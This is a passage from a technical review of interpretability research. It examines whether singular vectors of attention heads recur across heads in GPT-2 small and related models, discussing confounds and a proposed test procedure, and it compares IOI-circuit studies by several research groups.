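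The overlap that Staats and colleagues found between singular vectors and eigenvectors of the activation covariance fits this account but does not confirm it, because their measure takes the closest eigenvector even if the inputs vary little along it. In query, key and value matrices, the overlap was mainly in the singular vectors with the largest singular values, so this confound is likely to be worst in a search that compares only each head's strongest components. Searching only weak components doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because in some layers of Llama the vectors with the smallest singular values also showed overlap.

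Staats and colleagues found no notable overlap for the attention-output matrices in most of the layers they examined, although Pythia's had some in block 15. Write directions could still be subject to the confound, because the overlap compares the input side of a matrix with the covariance of that matrix's own inputs. The attention-output matrix's inputs are the combined value vectors of the heads, which have not yet reached the residual stream. The write directions are on the output side, and their relation to the stream's covariance remains untested.

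The strongest components still matter for prediction. When Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from one type of matrix in Pythia, removing the largest tenth consistently raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, substantially. But when such a component lies along a high-variance direction, a match between two heads is weak evidence that they share a specific feature, such as "this name has occurred before".

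Besides the covariance null model, another control is to remove the leading eigenvectors, say the first ten, from both matched vectors and compare what is left. If the match survives, a shared tendency to align with those eigenvectors cannot explain it. If the match disappears, the result is ambiguous, for the same reason that the covariance null model can hide a shared channel.

### Layer normalisation

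Before an attention layer reads a residual vector x, layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + β

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the 768 coordinates of x. The learned vectors γ and β also have 768 coordinates, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If D is the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal and C is the matrix that subtracts the mean, then the query matrix acts on the residual stream as W_Q D C, apart from β and the division by the standard deviation. The division changes a vector's length but not its direction. Because of D and C, the singular vectors of the raw weights are not the directions a head reads from the stream. To find those directions, one has to fold D and C into the query, key and value weights before the decomposition.

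Folding γ into the weights gives the right directions, but it can also make them more alike, because all heads in a layer share the same γ. If γ is 10 in one coordinate and 1 in the other 767, stretching random vectors by it raises their typical cosine from 0.036 to 0.12. The null model should therefore apply the same folding to its random vectors, so that the baseline includes the similarity created by γ.

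Subtracting the mean removes everything along the all-ones direction, the vector whose coordinates are all equal. Two heads that both write strongly in that direction could therefore match perfectly without the match affecting the model's computation. *From Weights to Concepts*, which decomposes attention heads in the image-text model CLIP, avoids this by subtracting means from the weights, so that no head reads or writes along the all-ones direction. In the notation used here, it multiplies the reading weights by C and replaces W_O with C W_O.

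Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much these preprocessing steps, which do not change the model's output, affect comparisons between heads in GPT-2 small. They ranked pairs of heads before and after preprocessing and compared the top 20 pairs for each kind of composition, 60 in all. Of these, 57 stayed in the top 20 when ranked by the projection kernel, but only 16 did when ranked by the composition score, including just one of the 20 for query composition.

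The heads' 64-dimensional subspaces barely move when the weights are folded and centred. This doesn't show that individual singular vectors are equally robust, because they can rotate within a subspace without affecting the projection kernel. The composition score depends on both the singular values and the directions of the individual vectors, and it changes a lot, so the vectors may be less robust than the subspaces.

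Two researchers can run the same script and get different singular vectors if their software preprocesses the weights differently. TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of work, used to fold and centre weights by default. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, version 3.0.0 (April 2026) introduced a new interface that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for preprocessing, and version 4.0.0 (September 2026) removed the old interface. A report of recurrence should therefore state the library version and the preprocessing.

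### Constant directions and the first token

The residual stream also contains directions along which the value is almost the same regardless of the text. Many heads could read such a direction and use it as a constant, like a bias term. The best-known examples involve massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, and attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token of a text often has massive activations and is also an attention sink.

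*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that at layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the residual vectors of the beginning-of-sequence token and the first newline are hundreds of times as long as the median token's. If one vector in a window of 2,048 tokens is 300 times as long as each of the others, its squared length is 90,000 times theirs, and it accounts for 98% of the total. A null model based on the covariance of these vectors would predict that nearly all directions match, so no real match could stand out. The covariance should exclude the first position and be computed after normalisation, which gives every token's vector about the same length.

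*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the effect to one layer, where the first token's vector suddenly grows and becomes nearly the same for every input. Its keys and queries then become very similar across inputs, and attention sinks appear in the following layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) finds that massive activations create nearly constant representations that persist across layers and act as implicit parameters of the model. It also finds that massive activations and attention sinks no longer occur together when normalisation is not placed before each layer, as it usually is. In standard models they do occur together, so a search for recurring singular vectors could pick up both.

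The expansion of the attention score shows what such a match would look like. Let s be the first token's normalised vector and μ the average normalised vector of ordinary tokens. A head that attends to the first token from almost everywhere needs a high value of x^T W_QK s for almost every x, and so also for their average:

μ^T W_QK s = sum over k of σ_k (u_k · μ)(v_k · s)

The easiest way to make this sum large is to have a strong component with u_k close to μ and v_k close to s. If many heads do this, the same pair of read directions will recur across layers, with μ on the query side and s on the key side. GPT-2's query biases could replace μ, in which case only s would recur. This would be recurrence in the strict sense. The recurring direction might well serve a purpose, such as giving the head somewhere to attend when it has nothing to copy, but it would carry no information about the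 text.

Constant directions also occur beyond the first token. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes a reference direction in the middle layers that MLP gates read, which sets how strongly they are inhibited at rest. Its cosine with the sink and massive-activation directions is at most 0.27, so removing those directions would leave most of it in place. In a randomly initialised copy of the model, the reference and sink directions have a cosine of 0.99, so an architecture can produce a common direction in the activations before any training.

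*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) summarises the disagreement over whether massive activations are a side effect of the architecture or something the model needs. Several changes to the attention mechanism shrink massive activations with little or no loss in language modelling performance, which suggests they are a side effect. On the other side, attention sinks are provably necessary for a certain class of computations, and some researchers argue that sinks prevent the representations of different tokens from mixing too much. To test whether massive activations are an improvised channel for stable, content-independent information, the paper's own experiment gave the model a second residual stream, but the massive activations remained.

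Researchers can study recurrence without settling this dispute, but they need to know whether a match lies along μ, along s or in the few coordinates with extreme values. They can measure the cosine similarity between every matched vector and each of these, remove them, and see whether the match remains. A match that depends on them belongs in the results as a shared constant direction, not as a shared feature of the text.

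### Weights that heads share outright

Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct uses grouped-query attention, in which the heads in a group share key and value weights. Many newer models use it, though GPT-2 small does not. The OV singular vectors of heads in one group can still differ, since each head multiplies the shared W_V by its own W_O. But because W_V is shared, a comparison of spans will show a perfect match on the value side even when the individual vectors differ.

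Shared weights may have distorted one result from Yamagiwa and colleagues. They tested how well several similarity measures rank pairs of heads from the same class above other pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking scores close to 0. For the value weights of induction heads in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where groups of heads share these weights, the projection kernel and two other measures scored 0.145, 0.141 and 0.141. In BLOOM-560M, where every head has its own value weights, the same three measures scored 0.006, 0.001 and 0.001. Sharing would explain both the higher scores in Qwen and the close agreement between three quite different measures.

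The control is to treat all heads that share a weight matrix as one head when counting matches on the side that matrix determines. Their query-side and write directions still count separately.

### Nearly equal singular values

The most common reason a search would miss a match is probably that two singular values are nearly equal. If two components of a head have exactly the same singular value, the decomposition does not uniquely determine their vectors. Rotating both read directions within their plane, and both write directions by the same angle within theirs, gives another valid decomposition of the same matrix. Software will return one of these infinitely many decompositions.

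When the values are merely close, the vectors are well defined but fragile. Consider the matrix

W = 1.01 e1 e1^T + 0.99 e2 e2^T

whose singular vectors are e1 and e2. Now add a small change, 0.05 (e1 e2^T + e2 e1^T). The new singular vectors are e1 and e2 rotated by an angle φ, where

tan 2φ = 2 × 0.05 / (1.01 − 0.99) = 5

This gives φ = 39 degrees. Changing the matrix by about 5% lowered the cosine between the old and new first singular vectors to 0.77. If the singular values had been 2 and 1, the same change would have rotated the vectors by only 3 degrees.

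Wedin's theorem, the counterpart for singular vectors of the Davis-Kahan theorem on eigenvectors, gives a general bound. Suppose a matrix W becomes W + E. Let θ_u and θ_v be the angles by which the two vectors of one component turn, and let ‖E‖ here mean the largest singular value of E. Let δ be the distance from the component's new singular value to the nearest of the other components' old ones, with zero included. Then

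sin² θ_u + sin² θ_v ≤ 2 ‖E‖² / δ²

Once the change is as large as the gap, the right-hand side reaches 2 and the bound no longer restricts the angles at all.

Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters for real heads. One objection to interpreting the singular vectors of a GPT-2 OV matrix was that nearly all its non-zero singular values appeared in a plot to be about 10, which would leave the vectors thoroughly mixed. The reply was that the drop to almost zero after the 64th value dominated the plot's logarithmic scale and made the other values look closer than they were. Without that drop, the values were reasonably spaced and decayed roughly exponentially to about 0.6.

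The reply rules out a near-tie among all 64 values, but neighbouring values would still be close. If they fell exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each would be only 4.4% smaller than the one before. The gap would be 0.44 at the top of the list and 0.03 at the bottom, so a change of 0.3% of the largest singular value could mix the weakest components. Two heads that share part of their computation differ by much more than this in the rest of their weights. Their individual vectors are therefore unlikely to match exactly, especially far down the list.

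The span of a group of neighbouring components is more stable than the individual vectors, provided a wide gap in singular values separates the group from the others. The control is to compare these spans by their principal angles, as well as comparing the individual vectors. Chance alignment is somewhat higher for spans than for single vectors. The best-aligned directions of two random five-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.13, so the threshold for a match has to depend on group size.

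*From Weights to Concepts* compares a head before and after fine-tuning by pairing its singular vectors one to one, choosing the pairs with the largest absolute cosine multiplied by both singular values. This keeps one vector from matching several others and gives strong components more weight. But if two components with similar singular values mix during fine-tuning, the score still falls, even when the matrix has barely changed.

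### Features that are not perpendicular

A head's singular vectors on each side are perpendicular to each other, and nothing forces the features it uses to be. Suppose head 1 reads two features, f1 and f2, with equal strength. Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.5. If the head sends them to perpendicular outputs g1 and g2, its matrix is

W = g1 f1^T + g2 f2^T

Its singular vectors on the input side point along f1 + f2 and f1 − f2, with singular values of 1.22 and 0.71. The singular values are well separated, so the vectors are stable, but neither vector is a feature. The first has a cosine of 0.87 with f1, and the second has a cosine of 0.5 with f1.

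Now suppose head 2 reads f1 and a third feature, f3, which has a cosine of 0.5 with f1 and is perpendicular to f2. Both heads read f1 at full strength, but the best match between their singular vectors has a cosine of only 0.67, so a search for near-identical vectors would miss the feature they share.

Comparing spans solves this case because both heads' read spaces contain f1, so the first principal angle between them is zero. Another method is to test how strongly each head responds to a candidate direction. If a third head reads only f1, then f1 is one of that head's singular vectors, and a search can supply it as a candidate. Head 1 turns f1 into a vector of length 1.12, which is 91% of the maximum length it can produce from a unit vector, so head 1 clearly uses f1 even though f1 is not one of its singular vectors.

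This limitation gets worse as a head reads more features. Each side of a head's decomposition has only 64 vectors, so if the head reads 100 features, at least 36 of them cannot have their own vector.

### Rotary position embeddings

In a model with rotary position embeddings, the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. If R_t is the rotation for distance t, the score is

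x^T W_Q^T R_t W_K y

so the head has a different QK matrix for every distance. A small example shows how much the singular vectors can change. Take a head with two dimensions, where W_Q and W_K both stretch e1 by 2 and leave e2 as it is. At distance zero, the rotation does nothing and the product has singular values 4 and 1, with e1 and e2 as its singular vectors. At a distance where the rotation is 90 degrees, both singular values are 2, and the decomposition no longer determines the vectors at all.

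Comparing two such heads therefore requires choosing a distance, such as one token for heads that attend to the previous token. Alternatively, one can compare the spans of W_Q and W_K, which the rotation doesn't change because it acts only between them. OV matrices contain no rotation, so they need no special treatment.

### A test for GPT-2 small

The following procedure combines these controls. Its numerical settings are reasonable starting points, and a careful study would vary them.

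1. Load the original weights and record the library version. For each head, replace W_Q, W_K and W_V with W_Q D C, W_K D C and W_V D C, using the γ of the layer normalisation that precedes the head. Replace W_O with C W_O.

2. Compute W_QK and W_OV for all 144 heads and decompose them. Label every singular vector with its head, its component number and its type: query read, key read, value read or write. Do not search the composition matrices.

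3. Find out which components are stable. Add random noise to each matrix, scaled so that the noise's largest singular value is 1% of the matrix's own, and decompose it again. Confine the noise to the head's own 64-dimensional input and output spaces, because noise spread over all 768 dimensions hardly mixes the components. After 20 repetitions, keep a component as an individual if both its vectors always have a cosine above 0.95 with the originals. Merge neighbouring components that mix into groups.

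4. Run the model on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. At each layer, after centring and rescaling but before multiplying by γ, record the average vector at the first position and the average over all other positions. Also record the coordinates with extreme values and the ten leading eigenvectors of the covariance, leaving out the first position.

5. Decide which claim to test before looking at any matches, for example that heads share write directions, or that the write directions of earlier heads match the query-side read directions of later ones. Compute the absolute cosines between individual vectors of different heads, and the principal angles between groups.

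6. Set the thresholds with null models. Rotate each head's original singular vectors at random, fold and centre the result as in step 1, and record the best match anywhere in the model. Repeat this several hundred times and take the value that 5% of the randomised models exceed, separately for individual vectors and for each size of group. Do the same with vectors drawn from the covariance.

7. For every match above the thresholds, remove the directions recorded in step 4 from both vectors, one kind at a time. Rescale what is left to length one and compute the cosine again. Report how much of each vector remained, because a cosine between two small remainders means little. If a match disappears, keep it in the results and note which direction explains it.

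8. Group the matches that remain into clusters, and report the number of distinct heads and layers in each.

9. Look for heads that use a cluster's direction without having it as a singular vector. Take the cluster's average direction f, after flipping signs so that its vectors agree, and compute the length of W f divided by the Frobenius norm of W for every head, using the transpose of W for query-side reads and for writes. A random direction gives about 0.036. Compare the spans of heads with much higher values.

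10. Check that the procedure can find a shared direction when there is one. Choose ten heads from different layers, change one medium-strength component in each so that all ten write along the same random direction, and run steps 2 to 9 on the altered model. If the planted direction does not turn up, failing to find recurrence in the real model is not evidence that there is none.

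## Do the same directions turn up in several heads of a known circuit?

The IOI circuit is a natural place to look for repeated directions because Wang and colleagues had already worked out, without using singular vectors, which of its heads communicate. Three groups of researchers have since split the heads of this circuit into singular components. All three found that a few of a head's 64 directions account for most of its effect on the task. Several heads also seem to write into one small subspace that a later head reads. The evidence doesn't establish that these heads share a single vector, mainly because the researchers compared heads by their effects and rarely by the angles between their directions.

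### Scoring one component at a time

Composition scores for whole heads had failed to pick out known connections, but Merullo and colleagues had more success scoring single components. For the inhibition head 8.6 and the name mover 9.9, component 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average of the head's components. If 64 scores were roughly normally distributed, the highest would be only about 2.4 standard deviations above the average by chance.

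The other inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, each have one dominant component. The duplicate token head 3.0 has two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which compose strongly with component 7.9.6 of inhibition head 7.9. In long sequences of random tokens with some repeats inserted, these two directions separated the repeated tokens from the others quite well.

A high composition score between two weight matrices doesn't show that the model uses the connection. To test this, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score, which is the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". They set the singular value of one component to zero and measured the inhibition score again on IOI sentences. Removing the best-composing component of an inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7 to 14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. These drops are modest, but each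 edit changed only one component in one of four inhibition heads.

They also tried the reverse, keeping one component in each inhibition head and removing the rest. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the best-composing component in each head, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value. Searching for recurrence only among each head's strongest components would therefore have missed this channel.

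Scoring single components did not work for key composition. The previous-token head 4.11 feeds the induction head 5.5, but none of its components stood out. One plausible reason is that 4.11 has to pass on which of about 50,000 possible tokens came before, whereas an inhibition head in the IOI task only has to indicate one of two names. Distinguishing that many tokens would need many directions, so heads that share this information would be more likely to share a subspace than a single vector.

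Merullo and colleagues partly replicated the result in Pythia-160m, a model about the same size as GPT-2 small. They found one inhibition head, 6.6, that communicates with a mover head, 9.5, mainly through component 6.6.2. An induction head also composes strongly with that component. Adding the fully trained component to earlier checkpoints of the model strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. However, with only one inhibition head to study, they couldn't test whether several such heads write along the same direction.

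### A signal about position

A single component writes along a line, so a researcher can set its output to any point on that line and observe the effect. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the write direction of component 8.10.1. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with the indirect object's name first and half with the other name first.

Moving the output one way shifted the name mover's attention away from the first name, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The component therefore carries a name's position, not its identity. Since the intervention bypassed the attention of head 8.10, the signal can't have come from the names in the sentence. Scaling the inhibition components of other inhibition heads also switched the name mover's attention by position, but scaling control heads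 or components with other functions did not.

The duplicate token channel works similarly but uses two dimensions. Adding a combination of the write directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, changed which name the name mover avoided.

### Could the patching result be an illusion?

Interventions on small subspaces can give misleading results. The usual intervention is patching, which replaces the activation along a direction with its value from another sentence. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes a "subspace illusion", in which changing the activation along a direction changes the model's output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

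A small example shows how the illusion arises. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose the order of the names sets the activation to either a or −a, but no later component reads a. Later components do read b, but in these sentences the activation along b is always zero. A researcher now patches along the mixed direction (a + b)/√2, taking the value from a sentence with activation a and inserting it into a sentence with activation −a. The value changes from −1/√2 to 1/√2, so the patch adds

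√2 × (a + b)/√2 = a + b

and the new activation is −a + a + b = b. Later components read this and change the output. The model seems to store the order of the names along (a + b)/√2, but the real information lay along a, where nothing read it, and the patch created a signal along b that is normally absent.

Merullo and colleagues responded by patching the inhibition channel between minimally different IOI sentences and measuring the effect in two ways. The fractional logit difference decrease measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name the patch removes; at 100%, no preference remains on average. Interchange accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction switches to the other name.

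| What the researchers patched | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition channel found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Baseline from Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0.0% |
| Single direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for the task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The directions from the weights work nearly as well as one found by gradient descent specifically for this task. Merullo and colleagues take this as evidence that these directions are a primary mechanism for choosing the name. But the illusion also produces large effects, so a large effect doesn't rule it out.

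The way they found the directions is better evidence, because a singular component of a head comes from the weights and does not depend on the patching result. An optimiser that looks for the largest effect may well settle on a mixture such as (a + b)/√2. The removal experiments help less, because in the example, removing the mixed direction from −a leaves (b − a)/2, which also has a component along b. A more direct test would split each patched direction into a part that later heads read and a part that they don't, and check whether the part they read varies with the order of the names in unedited sentences.

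### One line or three dimensions?

The IOI task has only two names to tell apart, so one direction is enough. Merullo and colleagues tested longer lists with their laundry list task. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They made 250 prompts for every list length from 3 to 20.

The inhibition heads were very active on this task and attended to the repeated objects. In ordinary web text, they were mainly active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. The same channel is therefore used for both name selection and recall from lists. Reuse of one channel across tasks is a different finding from several heads having the same singular vector.

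With more than two objects, scaling a single component moved the name mover's attention only to the first or the last object. The researchers then scaled three components at once (7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1), testing all 9,261 combinations of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. Some combinations moved the name mover's attention to the objects in between. Each position in the list had its own wedge-shaped region of the three-dimensional space, but at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and started to break up.

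Setting the three components to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. Choosing the region requires knowing where the correct answer is, so the gain shows that this space can control recall, but not that the model could have found the right region on its own.

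If the three heads all wrote in the same direction, their three settings would together determine only a position on a line. This argument is clearest for heads 8.6 and 8.10, which are in the same layer. If their write directions were parallel, later layers would receive only the sum of their outputs. The argument is less clear for head 7.9, which is one layer earlier and can also influence layer 8. Three parallel outputs would extend the range along the line, which might explain some of the gain in accuracy, but they would divide the space into flat slabs rather than wedges. The result therefore suggests that the heads write in different directions within a shared low-dimensional subspace.

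Merullo and colleagues report no cosines between the components, so it is unknown how different these directions are. The components' high composition scores with the same name mover, head 9.9, don't determine this. Even if two vectors each have a cosine of 0.6 with a third, their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.28 to 1. Because the researchers picked these components for composing strongly with 9.9, a fair chance level for the missing cosines would come from random directions inside the 64 dimensions that 9.9 reads on the query side. Those resemble each other more than random directions in the whole residual stream do.

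If two heads compose with the same later head, that is weak evidence that they share a direction. Of all the earlier components, 8.3.0 composes most strongly with the name mover's QK matrix, yet removing it lowers the inhibition score by less than 0.01, and scaling it does not select a name by position. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", its average attention to the noun was about 35% when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it did not. When Merullo and colleagues steered the model along the write direction of 8.3.0, the name mover's average attention to the word that 8.3 attends to rose from 9% to 12%, but the results were inconsistent across examples. The name mover apparently receives at least two kinds of signal, and a high composition score doesn't distinguish them.

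Component 7.9.6 provides the closest thing in their results to a channel that several heads write to and several heads read from. Starting from this component, they looked for earlier heads that write into it and later heads that read from it. Many heads of the IOI circuit stood out from the weights alone, much more clearly than with undecomposed matrices. But they made the comparison by eye, and heads that compose with the same component could still do so along quite different directions.

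### Following a signal upstream

A composition score depends only on the weights, so it can't show which directions the model uses on a particular sentence. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) study the IOI circuit by starting from the receiving head and its actual inputs. They expand an attention score into its 64 terms, σ_k (u_k · x)(v_k · y), and look for the few terms that account for the score.

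Usually a few terms are large and positive, while the others mostly cancel. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose a head had six terms of 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for a total score of 18. The last four sum to −1, and adding the 7 would make the sum positive, so the signal is the 12 and the 7.

On 256 IOI sentences, they applied this rule whenever a head gave more than half its attention to one token, excluding attention to the first token. The signal typically required 20 or fewer components, and often only two or three. They found similar sparsity in 256 excerpts of general text.

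The number of components a head uses varies with its function. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six, and the name mover 9.9 uses more. The duplicate token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense for a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical. The previous-token head 4.11 uses mainly one. Merullo and colleagues did not find a dominant component in 4.11, but they examined its OV matrix, which determines what the head passes on. Franco and Crovella examined its QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, so the two results don't conflict.

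To find where a signal came from, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head wrote along its directions. If o is the vector that an earlier head added to the attending token, its contribution is

sum over k in the signal of √σ_k (u_k · o)

For the attended token, v_k replaces u_k. The square root divides the strength of each component equally between the two tokens. Flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k would reverse a term of this sum, but one can always choose the signs so that u_k · x and v_k · y are both positive, because their product is positive for every component in the signal.

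The method keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution, then repeats the procedure from each of those heads that attends mainly to one token. Starting from the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, it maps the circuit using only ordinary runs of the model, with no edited sentences for comparison. When the map is limited to its most frequent connections, 52% of its heads belong to the published circuit (precision), and it includes 69% of that circuit's heads (recall).

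Many heads in the middle layers seem to contribute to the name movers when the calculation uses all 64 singular components. When it uses only the few that carry the signal, inhibition head 8.6 stands out as a source for both 9.9 and 10.0, and 7.3 and 7.9 also stand out for 9.9. But the method measures each contribution along the receiving head's own singular vectors, so the signals for 9.9 and 10.0 could lie along different directions in the output of 8.6. The trace would show two separate signals even if both heads received the same information.

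The interventions are weak evidence that heads share signals. Franco and Crovella removed a signal from an earlier head's output in two ways. A local removal affects only the input of one chosen later head, while a global removal affects everything downstream. Both changed how well the model chose the right name, although the residual vectors before and after a local removal generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999. The global removal sometimes had a larger effect than the local one, which Franco and Crovella attribute to several paths sharing the signal.

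That explanation is reasonable, but the result could occur without a shared singular vector. A random direction has on average 8% of its squared length inside the 64-dimensional read space of an unrelated head in GPT-2 small, so a global removal slightly changes the input of every later head, and it also reaches the MLPs. In other cases the local removal had the larger effect, presumably because other components altered the signal on the way. Comparing the two removals can't show whether several heads read the same direction or many heads just overlap loosely.

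### Attention that would not have happened

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) turn the tracing rule into a causal question. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written into that subspace. The token's raw score isn't enough to answer this, because softmax assigns attention based on how each token's score compares with the others.

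Their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the raw score of the chosen token minus the average raw score of the other tokens available to the head. This quantity is linear, so, like the raw score, it splits into singular components and into contributions from earlier layers. It is positive whenever the chosen token receives more than an equal share of attention.

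Franco and Crovella find what they call control signals, which cause attention sinks. In GPT-2 these signals act through the attended token, and in Gemma-2 2B through the attending token. In the abstract, they also claim "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads". If the coordination involves control signals, it may come from the constant directions that many heads can use to attend to the first token. Coordination between heads doesn't by itself imply that their singular vectors are close.

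In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use a further version of the method that makes the signals smaller. They pair every earlier component with every singular direction of the receiving head and estimate how much each pair raises the attention weight itself. They then remove the most important pairs one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. For IOI, this reduces the average circuit from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Across three tasks, most of the remaining signals use just one singular direction.

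The new version also handles rotary position embeddings. It moves the rotation from the QK matrix into the token vectors, so each head has one QK matrix for all distances, which makes tracing simpler. But the singular vectors now describe rotated tokens, so the residual-stream direction that each one corresponds to depends on the token's position. Even if two such heads have matching raw singular vectors, they may not read the same direction of the residual stream.

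Franco and colleagues then use their traces to compare sentences, and find that GPT-2's circuit for IOI depends heavily on which name comes first. The heads receive systematically different signals in the two cases. In a comparison of four languages, the model reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Two heads can therefore communicate on many inputs without using the same direction each time, so finding the same heads in two circuits is not evidence that both circuits use the same singular vectors.

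### Several functions in one head

Ahmad and colleagues study directions within heads rather than the connections between heads. They trained a sparse mask that multiplies each singular value by a number between 0 and 1. For IOI, the mask kept about 9% of the directions. The masked model chose the right name 70% of the time, compared with 79% for the full model. The chosen directions preserved the model's predictions much better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values.

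In the QK matrix of the name mover 9.6, they describe three functions:

- The strongest component gives the first token a score 20 to 25 times as large as any later token's, in every sentence they examined.
- The seventh component separates names from actions. Names such as "Jerry" average +3.5, while words such as "went" and "gave" average −4.4.
- The 28th component picks out names and tends to score a first mention higher than a repeat. The mask gave it a weight of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the strongest component.

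Ahmad and colleagues find some of these functions in other heads too. The strongest component favours the first token in heads 5.5, 9.1, 9.9 and 10.0 as well, and the seventh component of 10.0 also separates names from verbs. They call the recurring functions universal. But they match components by what they do, and they don't report cosines between the singular vectors of different heads. (That the separator is the seventh component in both 9.6 and 10.0 means nothing for recurrence, because the number is only its rank by strength within each head.)

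Ahmad and colleagues' own results show that two components can have the same function without sharing a direction. In head 9.9, the first and seventh components both favour the first token, and in head 10.0 the first and fifth do. The singular vectors in each pair are perpendicular, as any two on the same side of a decomposition must be. A simple explanation is that the first token has an unusual vector, and several directions can each pick up part of it. Some of the resemblance between heads may also come from the constant coordinate that Ahmad and colleagues add for the biases, which is not a direction in the residual stream.

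A different task, choosing between "he" and "she" after a sentence about a named person, gives a stronger hint of shared write directions. Multiplying a write direction by the model's unembedding matrix shows which words the direction promotes. Components 9.7.1 and 11.8.6 both promote "he" and "his". Components 10.9.0, 10.9.1 and 11.7.0 all promote "she" and "her", and three more, in heads 6.3, 9.7 and 11.8, promote "they" and "their".

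So heads in four different layers write along directions with similar effects on the output. However, 10.9.0 and 10.9.1 are perpendicular because they belong to the same head, even though their lists of top words are almost identical. Two perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.71 with a third vector that promotes "she", so both can promote the word without being similar to each other. The overlapping word lists make these components good candidates for recurrence, but confirming it would require the cosines between them.

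Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the pronoun directions affect behaviour by setting each one to its average value in sentences of the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". To reverse all the "she" predictions, they had to make the change several times as strong. The directions influence the choice of pronoun but don't fully determine it at their normal strength.

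### Where the three lines of work agree

The three groups mean different things by "direction", so their findings are less directly comparable than they look.

| | Merullo and colleagues | Franco and Crovella | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions examined | Mainly what the sending head writes | What the receiving head reads through its QK matrix | All singular directions of each head and MLP |
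| Way of choosing them | Composition score | Share of the attention score on one sentence | Trained mask |
| Number needed | One or two per sending head | Often two or three, up to about 20 | About 9% of all directions for IOI |
| Link between heads | Effect on the same later head | Amount written along the later head's directions | Similar function or similar output words |

These papers all find that a small part of a head accounts for most of what the head does in a task, and that this part is often not the one with the largest singular values. They differ on how well the weights alone can identify it. Merullo and colleagues recover much of the IOI circuit without running the model, while Franco and Crovella stress that the relevant singular vectors change with the input. These views are compatible if the weights provide several possible channels and the input determines which one the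 model uses.

The groups' results could also easily be compared directly for the connection from head 8.6 to head 9.9. Merullo and colleagues identify 8.6.2 as the component that sends the inhibition signal to 9.9, and Franco and Crovella identify the query-side directions along which 9.9 receives signals from 8.6. Cosines between the two would show whether a singular vector of 8.6 matches one of 9.9's or the signal is spread over several of 9.9's vectors. Repeating this for 7.9 and 8.10 would test whether the inhibition heads use the same read directions.

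The three groups' results agree, but they are not independent confirmations, because all three rely heavily on GPT-2 small and IOI sentences and concentrate on heads that Wang and colleagues had already linked to the task. The pronoun task and the greater-than task, in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than another, add some variety, but both also use short, fixed sentence patterns. Pythia-160m is about as small as GPT-2 small. Gemma-2 2B is larger, though still small for a current language model, and the work on it traces signals between heads without testing whether their singular vectors match. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether larger models handle long lists with a fundamentally different mechanism.

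## When is a singular vector a feature that the model uses?

Work on the IOI circuit shows that a few singular components of a head can matter for a task, but establishing what each component represents is harder. Calling a singular vector a feature means claiming that it represents one property of the input and that the model uses it for that property. If singular vectors are usually features, a recurring vector would mean a shared feature, but if they are usually mixtures of several features, a recurring vector would be hard to interpret and a lack of recurrence would prove little.

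### Singular vectors as lists of words

The easiest way to guess what a write direction means is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which ranks words by how much the direction promotes them. Ahmad and colleagues used this method on the pronoun components.

In 2022, two researchers did this for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one head in layer 22, successive singular vectors of the OV matrix promoted words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head in that layer, the words were mainly about places. The researchers estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were interpretable.

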